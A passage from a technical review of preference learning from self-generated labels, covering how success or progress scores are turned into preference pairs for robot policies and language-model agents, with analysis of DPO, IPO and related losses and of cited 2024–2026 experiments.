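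Margins also reduce the amount of training data. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, scored segments from 0 to 1 by how much progress a simulated robot arm made, and dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than the margin. Larger margins made the labels more accurate but left fewer of them. The trained policy did best with a margin of 0.6. At 0.95 the labels were almost perfect, but so few remained that the policy's success rate fell sharply.

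Accepting ties does not always improve training. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, tested two tie-aware methods on language-model agents in three text-based environments: BabyAI, where an agent moves around a grid and handles objects; BabaIsAI, a puzzle game with changeable rules; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO averaged 68% success, while the tie-aware versions averaged 65% and 60%. Neither produced a wider range of successful strategies than ordinary DPO.

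### Scoring segments by progress

Segments that F cannot score need another scoring method. Luu and colleagues use a small set of expert demonstrations to measure how far the robot has got through the task. A pretrained image model compares each of the robot's camera frames with frames from a demonstration. The progress score is high only if the robot has passed through the demonstration's stages in the right order and the scene now looks like the final frame. Being slower or faster than the expert does not lower the robot's score.

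Adding up the progress scores in each segment and preferring the higher total counts early progress again at every later step, because each score already includes all the progress made so far. For example, suppose segment A shows a robot standing still for four steps with its progress at 0.8, while segment B shows one advancing from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A's total is 3.2 and B's is 1.4, so A is preferred because its robot started further along, even though it made no progress during the segment.

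Luu and colleagues use the change in progress instead. If p(t) is the progress score at step t, a segment that covers steps t + 1 to t + L gets

R(σ) = p(t + L) − p(t)

Now A scores 0 and B scores 0.4, which gives the right preference. Rewarding each step for the progress it added and summing the rewards would give the same result, because the intermediate scores cancel out. The paper says the progress score never falls, but under its own formula this is true only of the part that records completed stages. The part that compares the current frame with the final one can fall, so a robot that finishes a task and then undoes it can get a negative score.

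A task may have several good solutions, so the program scores each segment against several demonstrations and keeps the highest score. A robot can therefore follow one expert at first and another later. On Square, which requires placing a square nut on a rod, using the average score instead of the highest lowered the success rate from 72.0% to 52.7%.

The main experiments used Robomimic, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Luu and colleagues started from policies that succeeded about 40% of the time, collected 500 attempts per task, and trained on pairs from these attempts and about 120 demonstrations (80 for Tool Hang). The table compares the two ways of scoring segments.

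| Task | Success with summed progress | Success with change in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 32.0% | 96.7% |
| Move a can to a bin | 70.7% | 89.3% |
| Place a nut on a rod (Square) | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 47.3% | 58.7% |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool (Tool Hang) | 41.3% | 56.0% |

On the cube task, labels from summed progress left the policy below its starting success rate of 44.0%. Labels from the change in progress helped on every task with this progress measure, but lowered success on three of the five tasks with dynamic time warping, an older way of matching attempts to demonstrations. Dynamic time warping does not reliably check that the robot has completed every stage, so changes in its score are a poor measure of progress.

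Luu and colleagues also trained policies on labels from the benchmark's own reward. These policies did about as well as those trained on progress labels on most tasks with detailed rewards, but worse on the hammer and tool-hanging tasks, where the reward was sparse. Most pairs of segments on those tasks get nearly the same reward, as they would under a success test.

Much of the improvement came from including the demonstrations in the training pairs as expert behaviour to prefer, not just from using them to label the robot's own attempts better. In another experiment, Luu and colleagues used the demonstrations to score segments but left them out of the pairs. Success at lifting the cube was only 32.7%, compared with 95.3% when the pairs included 40 demonstrations. Success with the can was 64.7% without them and 88.0% with 40.

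Segments also have to be long enough to show progress. On Square, success was 54.3% with segments of 100 steps, 71.3% with 150 and 72.0% with 200.

A second experiment used GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained robot model, on ten two-part tasks, with five demonstrations and 20 attempts per task. The program compared only segments that began at nearly the same level of progress, to avoid pairing the start of one attempt with the end of another. It kept 47,878 of 100,000 candidate pairs after applying a margin of 0.1. Average success rose from 50.5% to 72.1%, compared with 64.8% for a policy that imitated the demonstrations and the successful attempts. But on one task, putting two moka pots on a stove, none of the 20 attempts had succeeded, and even with the demonstrations, success after training was only 1.3%.

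Instead of F, this method needs demonstrations, camera images and a good image model. It also assumes that a robot should keep moving towards the goal. If the robot has to put down an object and move an obstacle before continuing, the score may fall even though those steps are necessary. Because the label depends on resemblance to an expert, it may be closer to the intended objective than a bare success test, but it may also penalise a good method that none of the experts used.

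### Comparing actions from the same state

Another way to remove the shared 60% is to start both attempts at the point where they diverge. Ko and colleagues do this with language-model agents in environments that a program can reset to an earlier state.

The program starts with a successful trajectory and selects up to five points spread along it. At each point it restores the environment, and a larger expert model suggests up to three alternatives to the agent's action. The expert carries out each suggestion and continues the task from there, and the environment reports success or failure. The resulting branches share the same past but differ in their next action, so a preference for a successful branch over a failed one applies to a particular decision rather than to the whole attempt.

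Without branching, the program has to compare separate attempts at the first point where they differ, and 79.3% of these pairs fell in the first 20% of the trajectory. With branching, 56.4% of the pairs came from the second half. Branching also raised ordinary DPO's success rate from 76% to 84% on BabyAI and from 78% to 94% on BabaIsAI.

The label can still be wrong, because the outcome also depends on what the expert does after the action. The expert, with 122 billion parameters, might rescue a bad move that the agent, with only 1.7 billion, could not recover from. But a weaker expert was worse overall. When Ko and colleagues replaced the original expert with a model of 35 billion parameters, success on BabyAI fell from 92% to 87%.

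Branching exposes another problem with success-or-failure labels. If three branches succeed and one fails, the labels mark the failure as worse but don't determine how often to choose each success. Training may settle on one success and abandon the others, even though F scores them equally.

Ko and colleagues measured strategy diversity by dividing the number of distinct successful strategies by the number of attempts. The starting model, trained to imitate successful trajectories, averaged 66% success and 0.36 strategies per attempt. Ordinary DPO raised success to 68% but lowered the strategy score to 0.31. Their method, Direct Diversity Optimization, raised success to 76% and the strategy score to 0.40.

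When one branch succeeds and the other fails, the method prefers the success with certainty, as before. When both succeed, it sets the target odds to the square root of the starting model's odds, which makes them more even. If the starting model chooses one branch four times as often as the other, the target is twice as often. On BabyAI, using the square root gave 92% success, compared with 90% for keeping the original odds and 87% for an even split. The starting model's preferences apparently contain some useful information about which successful branch to favour.

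Having alternative strategies helps an agent when something goes wrong. On BabyAI, Ko and colleagues took successful attempts, replaced one action with a different valid one, and let the agent continue. Agents trained with their method still finished the task 75.2% of the time, versus 69.7% for ordinary DPO. More randomness did not give DPO the same benefits. At a high randomness setting, it found nearly as many strategies per attempt (0.39) as their method, but its success rate was 67%.

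The method depends on restoring states exactly and on having a more capable model, the expert, to explore the branches. States can be restored in a text game or a coding task in a resettable environment, but not after a robot has dropped a glass or an agent has sent an email. On BabyAI and BabaIsAI, branching used 28.6 requests to the expert for each distinct successful trajectory, compared with 65.3 when the expert started from scratch every time.

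### Matching decisions across attempts

When a program can't restore a state, it can look for attempts that happened to reach the same state. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this within groups of eight attempts at the same task, so it needs no extra attempts.

Zhang and colleagues match decisions by both the current state and the progress already made, because the same state can recur at different stages of a task. In one household task, an agent stood at the same countertop twice with nothing in its hands, but by the second visit it had already found and moved an object it needed. An action on the second visit looks better only because less of the task remains. Programmers define progress with rules for each task.

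The eight attempts are split into two fixed halves of four. From the first half, the program picks two attempts that reached a matching point and then took different actions. It checks the second half for attempts that took each of those actions in the same context, and marks the action with the higher success rate in that half as preferred. It then repeats the process with the halves swapped.

Suppose two shopping agents have found the right product but not yet chosen a size. One clicks "buy now" and the other selects a size. In the other half of the group, one agent bought the product at this point and failed, while two selected a size and succeeded. The program therefore labels selecting a size as the better action. The first two agents' own outcomes don't count towards the label, so a lucky success can't make the actions that preceded it look good.

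One or two outcomes are weak evidence, so labels don't all count equally. Each has the weight

|difference in success rates| × n / (n + κ) × q

where n is the number of supporting attempts for the action with less evidence, κ is a constant that reduces the weight when n is small, and q is a factor set by how exact the match is. This is more cautious than the basic algorithm, in which every label counts in full. During training on WebShop, the average difference in success rates was 0.781, but the average weight was only 0.208.

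That caution seems justified. Across three training runs on WebShop, the program produced 1,990 preferences, and 78% of them had just one supporting attempt for the action with less evidence. Only about 9% came from exact state matches, while the rest came from matches that ignored some details. Zhang and colleagues also checked the outcomes of the original pairs of attempts. The preferred attempt succeeded and the other failed in 1,093 pairs, the reverse happened in 124, and both had the same outcome in 773. The labels were therefore right about nine times out of ten when the outcomes differed, although an attempt's outcome also depends on everything the agent did afterwards.

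The gains varied a lot. Zhang and colleagues added these preferences to an existing reinforcement learning method, GraphGPO, and ran each version three times. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, average success rose from 92.60% to 93.65% with a small model and from 94.84% to 96.30% with a larger one. On WebShop, two older models improved by only 1.09 and 0.47 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between runs. Two newer models improved by 3.96 and 5.16 points, and the new method did better in all six of their runs.

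Further tests support how the method builds its labels. With one of the newer models, judging actions by outcomes from the same half of the group lowered success by about 2.4 points, and giving all labels equal weight lowered it by about 1.6. Matching by both state and progress beat matching by state alone by 4 to 10 points.

The main weakness is a shortage of matches. Each update used 128 attempts but produced fewer than three preferences on average, and about a third of updates produced none. The average fell from 3.99 preferences per update early in training to 2.08 near the end, probably in part because fewer attempts failed. The preferences therefore supplement the main training signal and could hardly replace it.

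The method needs more information than the final success label, but F sometimes already contains it. On WebShop, the method's progress rules use the scorer's separate checks for price, product attributes and selected options. A programmer who has written F as several checks may therefore be able to use them for matching. In a single run with the smallest model, simply adding the progress checks to the reward gave 69.84% success, compared with 78.13% for the method.

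### Finding where an attempt fails

A failed attempt can contain a lot of good work. In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) try to find the stage where the attempt went wrong, so that training can discourage that stage more strongly than the ones before it. They study robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, and label individual steps instead of pairs.

A programmer first divides the task into stages and writes a test for whether each one is complete. Putting a block on a coaster, for example, has four weighted stages: reaching the block (0.10), grasping it (0.25), carrying it (0.20) and placing it (0.45). In simulation, the program can read the exact positions of the robot and the objects, so it can calculate which stage an attempt reached and its progress within that stage.

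Suppose the robot drops the block halfway through the carrying stage. The attempt earns 0.10 + 0.25 + half of 0.20, or 0.45. Every step in the carrying stage gets a reward r of 0, while the steps in the two completed stages get 0.45. Training then turns each reward into a signed label:

y = 2r − 1

A positive label encourages a movement and a negative one discourages it. The carrying steps get −1 and the reaching and grasping steps get −0.1, so training slightly discourages reaching and grasping even though the robot did both correctly. Those steps get a positive label only if the attempt scores more than 0.5, which in this task means getting at least three quarters of the way through the carrying stage. These labels are much better than giving every step −1, but they don't fully separate good steps from bad ones.

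Chen and colleagues checked whether the method finds the stage where a failure begins. They reset the simulator to various points in each of 192 failed attempts and let the robot try again 16 to 32 times from each point. They defined the start of the failure as the point where the robot's chance of recovering fell below 50%. The method picked the correct stage in 78.1% of attempts, compared with 52.1% for always guessing the most common stage. It placed the failure too early in 14.1% of attempts and too late in 7.8%.

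In simulation, these labels led to 79.4% success, compared with 67.7% for labels based only on the final outcome. The evidence from real robots is less clear. Chen and colleagues tested three tasks with 30 attempts each, under familiar conditions and again with different lighting, backgrounds and object positions. With the stronger of two robot models, their method succeeded in 84.4% of attempts under familiar conditions and 72.2% under the new ones. A standard reinforcement learning method that used only the final outcome reached 81.1% and 67.8%. Each figure is based on 90 attempts, so the uncertainty is larger than these differences. When the standard method also used the stage information, it reached 83.3% and 70.0%, so about half of the advantage may come from how the method trains the policy rather than from the labels.

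The same stage tests could improve the basic algorithm, although Chen and colleagues did not use them this way. The program could draw dispreferred segments only from the stage where an attempt failed. The shared reaching movement would then no longer appear among those segments, unless the program located the failure too early.

Finding the failure requires a simulator that closely matches the real task and a policy that already works some of the time. Without initial training on demonstrations, success stayed close to zero. The programmer also has to know how to do the task and choose a weight for each stage. Chen and colleagues estimate that a new task takes about two hours and 35 lines of code. Moderate changes to the weights made little difference, but reversing their order reduced simulated success to 63.3%, worse than using the final outcome alone.

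## Training on self-labels and what it gains over using the score directly

Once the buffers hold successes and failures, the pairs can be used to train the policy. The usual method fits a reward model to the pairs and runs reinforcement learning on its output. Newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs. Both approaches need a reason to use pairs at all, because reinforcement learning could use the score F directly.

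### The self-learning loss

Take a segment A from the success buffer and a segment B from the failure buffer, and let d be the reward model's total for A minus its total for B. Hu and colleagues fit the reward model by minimising the average of

loss = −log P(A over B) = log(1 + exp(−d))

This is the Bradley–Terry penalty with the answer fixed in advance, since the segment from the success buffer always wins.

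The derivation starts from R*, the ideal reward under F, whose preferences the reward model should predict. If R* prefers A with probability p*, and the reward model predicts p, the usual measure of the mismatch is the cross-entropy:

H = −p* log p − (1 − p*) log(1 − p)

When p* is 1, the second term disappears and H becomes −log p, the loss above. The derivation therefore assumes that R* exists and that p* is close to 1 for every pair.

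The first assumption is mild if F is the sum of a per-step score f. Then f can serve as R*, because a policy that collects the most f also has the highest F. The assumption is stronger when F depends on the order of events. For example, if a robot has to press a button before opening a door, a reward computed only from the current state is the same at the open door whether or not the robot pressed the button first. *RLAF* (2025) handles such tasks with an automaton, a small program that records which subtasks the agent has completed. One version scores behaviour by the number of completed subtasks and the distance to the next one, turns the scores into preferences, and learns a reward from them without human labels.

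R* is also not unique. Doubling every reward doubles every gap but leaves the best policy unchanged, so "converging to R*" does not specify a single set of reward values.

The freedom to scale R* makes the second assumption, that success segments always earn far more under R* than failure segments, easier to satisfy. If every success segment earned even slightly more than every failure segment, multiplying R* by a large enough constant would bring p* arbitrarily close to 1. But scaling doesn't help when the same reaching movement appears in both buffers, because the reward gap between the two copies is zero.

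The problem is worse when the failed attempt contains the better movement. For example, one robot might reach smoothly for the handle and then fail to turn it, while another fumbles its reach but opens the door. If R* is 3 for the smooth reach and 2 for the fumbled one, p* for the fumbled reach is 27%. Multiplying R* by ten lowers p* to 0.005%, but the label still treats it as 100%.

The assumption therefore requires the worst stretch of any success to be better than the best stretch of any failure. That may be roughly true for a walking robot that either stays upright or lies on the floor for the whole attempt, but it is false for opening a door, because most attempts begin the same way.

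The derivation by Hu and colleagues shows that, where the second assumption holds, minimising this loss is nearly the same as matching the preferences of R*. This is a weaker result than they claim, which is that the reward model converges to R*. The loss also has no minimum at any finite reward.

### Why no gap is ever large enough

The table shows the loss for a single pair as the gap grows, first with a label that puts all its weight on the success segment and then with one that puts 95% there.

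| Gap d | Predicted chance that the success segment wins | Loss, certain label | Loss, 95% label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| 2.94 | 95% | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.500 |

When a label is certain, a larger gap always gives a smaller loss, so training keeps pushing the gap wider. This pressure fades quickly and is about 2,600 times weaker at a gap of 10 than at a gap of 2. In practice, the gap stops growing when training stops or the pressure becomes too weak to matter.

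Conflicting labels can also stop the gaps from growing. If one kind of segment beats another in 90% of pairs and loses in the rest, the gap that fits these labels best is log 9, or about 2.2. But with enough training, a neural network may learn to separate the successes from the failures in its data by some trivial difference, such as the arm's starting position, and the gaps can then grow again.

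Large gaps in the learned reward do harm only when the policy also trains on something else, which it often does. For the Go1 robot, Hu and colleagues added the learned reward to hand-written terms for speed, stability and smooth motion. If the gaps in the learned reward grow fivefold, the smoothness terms unintentionally fall to a fifth of their former relative weight. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the reinforcement learning algorithm that the methods in the paper's simulated tests build on, also gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. Unless the program adjusts that bonus, larger rewards outweigh it and the robot explores less.

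One remedy is to cap the reward at each step, but a cap of 1 in either direction is loose because the total rewards of two 50-step segments can still differ by 100. Penalising large gaps works better. For example, adding 0.01 × d² to the loss, where d is the gap, puts its minimum at a gap of about 2.8.

Soft labels have a similar effect. If the label gives the success segment a probability q, the best gap is log[q / (1 − q)], which is 2.94 for q = 95% and 4.6 for q = 99%. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning Via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) uses such labels for human preferences and reports that they reduce overfitting in the reward model.

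Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers looks similar but does not fix this problem. It caps the prediction at 95%, but the loss still falls towards 0.051 as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

A programmer with a graded F could also make the label's confidence depend on the difference in score. In the earlier door example, setting q = 1 / [1 + exp(−0.05 × difference in degrees)] would give a label of 98.6% for T1 over T6, which are 85° apart, and 55% for T3 over T4, which are 4° apart. This recovers the information lost by using a threshold, but it requires choosing one more number. Segments would still get a confidence based on their whole trajectories, even though the segments themselves may be identical.

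### Training the policy without a reward model

DPO does without a reward model by treating the policy itself as one. Its derivation starts from a common objective in language-model training: get a high reward without straying far from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before preference training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the new policy often does things the reference would rarely do, and β sets how much it counts:

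maximise E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The best policy under this objective takes the reference probability of each trajectory and multiplies it by exp(r(τ)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Turning that around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(τ) = β log[π(τ) / π_ref(τ)] + a constant for the task

The constant is the same for two attempts at the same task, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. If τ⁺ is the preferred trajectory and τ⁻ the other, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−d)) again, with

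d = β × ( log[π(τ⁺) / π_ref(τ⁺)] − log[π(τ⁻) / π_ref(τ⁻)] )

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a successful attempt by 2 and lowered that of a failed one by 1. The difference is 3, and multiplying it by β = 0.1 gives a gap d of 0.3. The modelled probability that the success is preferred is then 57%, and the loss is 0.55. The difference would have to grow to 39 for that probability to reach 98%.

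Zhang and Ying point out in *Sign-SZPO* that the derivation's step from rewards to policy works only for one-shot choices or for environments that respond in a fixed way, so it doesn't hold for trajectories in general. A policy controls its own actions but not how the environment responds. If the same purchase sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails because an item sells out, the formula requires raising the probability of the successful attempt and lowering that of the failed one, even though the agent did the same thing in both.

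Labels treated as certain are also more dangerous here, because d now measures how far the policy has moved. If d grows without limit, the probability of the failed attempt goes to zero relative to that of the success. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that this happens whatever the value of β, the weight on the KL term that is supposed to keep the policy near the reference. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), a separate reward model gives some protection because it provides regularisation that DPO removes.

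#### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed a different objective, identity preference optimisation (IPO), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The policy maximises the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1, minus the same KL penalty. This probability replaces a reward that can grow without limit.

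Suppose there are only two options, A always beats B, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. Against an option drawn from the reference, A wins 75% of the time and B wins 25%, counting a match against itself as half a win. Switching from B to A therefore raises the win rate by only 0.5, which the KL penalty can balance. The optimal policy chooses A over B at odds of exp(0.5/β) to one, so it chooses A 73% of the time with β = 0.5 and about 99.3% with β = 0.1. DPO trained on labels that always mark A as the winner heads towards choosing A 100% of the time for any β.

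The resulting loss is a squared error with a finite target:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the quantity in the large brackets of the DPO formula, before multiplying by β. Training pushes h up when it is below the target and pulls it back when it overshoots. A similar squared error on the gap would work for a reward model too.

IPO still controls only the ratio between the two options in a pair, not how likely either of them is, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 40% each and a third option, C, 20%. With β = 0.5, the loss is zero if A and B end up at about 2.7% and 1%, because their ratio is right. But C, which appeared in no pair, now gets more than 96%. Training on self-labels risks this kind of drift when the buffers cover only a small part of what the policy could do.

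#### Contrastive preference learning

*Contrastive Preference Learning*, by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, uses a different method suited to segments of robot behaviour. It assumes that people judge a segment by its regret, or how much worse its actions were than the best ones available, rather than by its total reward. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the quality of an action relative to the best policy equals a constant α times the log-probability that the best policy gives it. A segment's score is therefore the sum of the policy's log-probabilities for its actions, with later steps discounted. Training raises that sum for preferred segments relative to dispreferred ones, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

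The method recovers the best policy if it has unlimited preferences from a judge who follows the regret model with some noise. Self-labels don't meet this condition, because they mark one movement as the certain winner even when the two are identical.

The problem with finite data is similar to IPO's. Many policies fit the same pairs equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues first train the policy to imitate the data, then multiply the dispreferred segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred segments have log-probabilities of −10 and −12. Raising both by 4 leaves the plain gap at 2, but with λ = 0.5 the gap rises from −4 to −2, so training now favours policies that stay close to the behaviour in the data.

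The experiments covered six Meta-World tasks, with 2,500 attempts per task from policies that succeeded about half the time. The method matched earlier approaches based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters, and beat them on five of the six tasks when it had more comparisons for each segment. The labels came from a script that estimated regret using a policy already trained to 100% success. Such labels give far better information about each segment than a success test does, so the results are little evidence of how the method would perform on self-labels.

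#### Using only the direction of the preference

Zhang and Ying drop the Bradley–Terry formula. Their algorithm nudges the policy's parameters in a random direction, runs batches of attempts with the old and the nudged policy, and asks a judge which batch is better. It repeats the comparison several times and moves the parameters in that direction or the opposite one, depending on the majority vote. The update doesn't depend on how strongly the judge prefers one batch, so there is no gap to inflate.

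The proof that this works assumes that the chance of preferring one batch over the other rises smoothly with the difference in their rewards. If a program always picks the batch with the higher average F, that chance jumps from 0 to 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover this case. A programmer who has F could also use the size of the difference between the two averages, which the vote doesn't record.

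### Why not optimise F itself?

The program computes every self-label from F, so the labels can't contain more information than F and usually contain less. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats learning from preferences as an extension of learning from a score at the end of each trajectory, "with weaker feedback". Any benefit from self-labels must therefore come from how training uses them.

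The usual reason is that F arrives late, whereas a reward model gives the robot a number at every step. But that benefit does not require pairs. The same paper fits a reward model to final scores first, then adapts it to preferences by changing the loss, with the same guarantee on how much data the learner needs. In its simplest form, fitting to scores means choosing step rewards that add up to F, by minimising

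(sum of step rewards in τ − F(τ))²

For the door, the rewards in an 85° attempt should add up to 85 and those in a 20° attempt to 20. Because these targets are finite, fitting them doesn't push the rewards to keep growing. If both attempts begin with the same reaching movement, the model can give it the same reward in both and attribute the difference in totals to what came afterwards. Self-labels on short segments have trouble with this case. Ordinary reinforcement learning often also uses a value function, which learns to predict future reward from each state and so can learn to predict more reward once the hand is on the handle.

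Training on pairs has some advantages over fitting the score. Pairs use only the order of the scores, so switching from degrees to radians changes nothing as long as the threshold is converted too. They also limit the influence of outliers. If a simulator glitch gives one attempt a score of 10,000, fitting the scores would distort the whole reward model, while in a pair that attempt counts the same as any other success.

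Self-labels also make it easy to combine F with human comparisons, since both kinds of label train the same reward model through the same formula. Adding F to a learned reward requires choosing a weight, and the right weight may change during training as the learned reward changes in scale. Self-labels remove the need for this weight, which Hu and colleagues present as a benefit of their method, but how often the reward model trains on self-labels still affects how much influence F has.

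Finally, pairs allow the use of methods such as DPO, which train on stored attempts without reinforcement learning. For a language model, this can save a lot of computing, because running new attempts often uses the most.

The case for self-labels is therefore strongest when F only tests for success and some human comparisons are also available. A score like the Go1 robot's can already serve as a reward, so the case for self-labels is weakest there.

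### What Hu and colleagues tested

Hu and colleagues added self-labels to existing preference-learning methods and compared the results on six Meta-World tasks and three DMControl tasks, with five runs per task. Their main version builds on Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), by Liu, Bai and colleagues. MRN trains the reward model and the policy together, and adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's estimates of future reward fit the labelled preferences. Other comparisons included PEBBLE, which starts with free exploration and recalculates old rewards as the reward model improves, and SURF, which uses the reward model to label extra pairs. SAC trained on the benchmark's own step-by-step reward served as an upper bound.

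With self-labels, MRN beat all the conventional preference methods on all six Meta-World tasks, and PEBBLE and SURF also improved. MRN with self-labels reached 100% success on the window-opening task with only 100 comparisons from the teacher. On the hammering task it beat SAC, which was supposed to be the upper bound. Hu and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's reward for hammering may be poorly designed. This is plausible, since SAC maximised that reward while the experiment counted successes. The extra training time was modest, about 15% on the door-opening task.

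On DMControl, self-labels helped the cheetah and the four-legged robot reach their target speeds but did not help the walker. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the walker's task being simple enough to learn from a few comparisons.

Further tests on door opening, with teacher budgets of 100, 400, 700 and 1,000 comparisons, fit that explanation. With 100 or 400, the conventional methods almost never learned to open the door, while the versions with self-labels had a reasonable chance. The difference shrank as the budget grew. However, these budgets count only the teacher's answers, and the self-labelling method also had a success test it could apply to every attempt, which the conventional methods lacked.

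#### Errors in the teacher's labels

Hu and colleagues also flipped 10% and 20% of the teacher's labels. Every method got worse, but MRN with self-labels held up better than MRN alone, as expected, since the flips affected only the teacher's labels. If F labelled half the reward model's pairs, flipping 20% of the teacher's labels would corrupt only 10% of the total. The experiment did not add errors to F, so it doesn't show how well the method works with a bad fitness function.

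#### Removing the teacher, adding F and copying successes

Three other experiments tried to find out where the improvement came from.

In one comparison, SAC trained on a reward model fitted only to self-labels. It made some progress but did worse than MRN trained on both kinds of label. Hu and colleagues conclude that the teacher is crucial. That is probably right, because a success test gives little information about the early steps. But the comparison removed both the teacher and MRN's way of adjusting the reward model, so the teacher may not account for the whole difference.

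In another, they added F straight to MRN's learned reward at each step:

r = learned reward + W × f

Hu and colleagues tried weights W of 0.5, 1, 5 and 20. All did worse than self-labels, and the results depended heavily on the weight. This is the paper's most direct evidence for turning F into labels instead of using it as a reward, but it tests only one way of using F as a reward. They did not train SAC on f alone or fit a reward model to the scores. Either comparison would have come closer to testing whether the pairs themselves help.

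The last experiment replaced self-labels with behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to copy the actions in successful attempts. On average, MRN's success rate was 48% higher with self-labels than with behaviour cloning. On two tasks, behaviour cloning was worse than adding nothing, with success falling from 64% to 20% at sweeping a ball into a hole and from 40% to 30% at opening a drawer. Hu and colleagues offer two reasons. A policy that copies both smooth and clumsy successes tends to average them, and the average of two workable movements may not work. Copying also pulls the policy in a different direction from the learned reward. Another difference is that behaviour cloning ignores failures, while every self-labelled pair includes one.

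#### How strong the statistics are

The paper compares five runs of each method. MRN with self-labels did significantly better than MRN alone (t = −2.72, p = 0.032). It did not differ significantly from SAC trained on the benchmark's own reward (t = 0.51, p = 0.63), which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that it approaches the upper bound.

The first result is reasonable evidence of an improvement, but the second is weak evidence of equality. With five runs on each side, a difference has to reach about one and a half standard deviations to be significant in this kind of test, so SAC could be a good deal better without the difference being significant.

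#### The teacher was a script

The teacher in the simulated experiments was a script, although the paper describes its first phase as training on human preferences. The script chose between segments with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it picked the worse of two segments 27% of the time when their totals differed by 1, even before anyone flipped a label.

The teacher for the physical Go1 robot was also a script. It answered the 1,000 comparisons using two penalties, one for the wrong body height and one for a body that was not level. Nothing else a person might notice, such as the smoothness of the walk, affected its answers. One test required the robot to keep its body tilted by 30°, but the second penalty, as written, favours a level body. If Hu and colleagues left it unchanged, the teacher penalised the tilt the test required, and only the self-labels favoured it. That would help explain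 why the version without self-labels failed to hold the right posture.

The robot results are photographs and simulator images, not measurements. They show the self-labelling method on the real robot but the ordinary method only in simulation. They are a good sign that a policy trained on self-labels can still work when moved from simulation to hardware, but they don't measure how much the self-labels contributed.

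Hu and colleagues used fitness values, F, both to train their method and to evaluate it on the Meta-World and DMControl tasks, while the competing methods learned from comparisons based on a different reward. The study shows that self-labels are a good way to raise F when the teacher's comparisons are scarce, but it doesn't test whether people would prefer the result.

### Language-model agents

Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO) is an early version of the idea for language-model agents. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied it to models that are now several generations old. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate expert trajectories. The agent then attempted every training task once, and a program compared each attempt's final score with the expert's. They discarded ties, labelled the higher-scoring trajectory in each remaining pair as preferred,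 and used DPO to train the agent on these pairs of whole trajectories.

The table compares ETO with three alternatives. "Imitation plus own successes" adds the agent's successful attempts to the expert data. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains directly on the final score. The figures are average scores out of 100. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld results come from task variations the agent had not seen in training.

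| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation plus own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO on the final score | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Adding successes hardly helped, so the failures seem to carry useful information. PPO did especially badly on ALFWorld, where the score is only 0 or 1. This result is now a much weaker argument for turning scores into pairs than it was at the time, when it looked strong, because the reinforcement learning method that Zhang and colleagues used as their starting point in 2026 reached over 92% success on ALFWorld, though with newer models.

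The gains from ETO also ran out quickly. A second round helped on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but performance fell after the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second left the agent worse than it had been after imitation alone. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, since each round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories. Labels treated as certain would make that worse, because DPO keeps widening the gap on pairs the model already gets right.

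Training was less stable when the pairs consisted of single actions, judged by the final score of the attempt that followed, instead of whole trajectories. With the same settings, the average score on WebShop was 8.3 for single actions and 67.4 for whole trajectories. A lower learning rate and a larger β raised the single-action average to 62.8, still below imitation. Song and colleagues suspect that one final score is too rough a measure of a single action.

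#### Without an expert

Most of ETO's pairs rely on an expert, so they are only partly self-labels. In an experiment closer to pure self-labelling, Song and colleagues skipped imitation, let the untrained agent attempt each WebShop task several times, and used the scores to pair its better attempts with its worse ones.

The untrained agent averaged 17.9, and ETO lowered its average to 12.5. Training it to copy its own successful attempts raised the average to 48.4, and applying ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2. This reverses the result for robots, where copying successes did much worse than self-labels. One likely reason is that the robots' reward model was already learning from the teacher, while the untrained language model had nothing else to learn from. A preference pair trains the model to make one attempt more likely than another, which it can do by making both less likely, whereas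 copying raises the probability of an attempt that worked.

#### Pairs from an expert instead of a score

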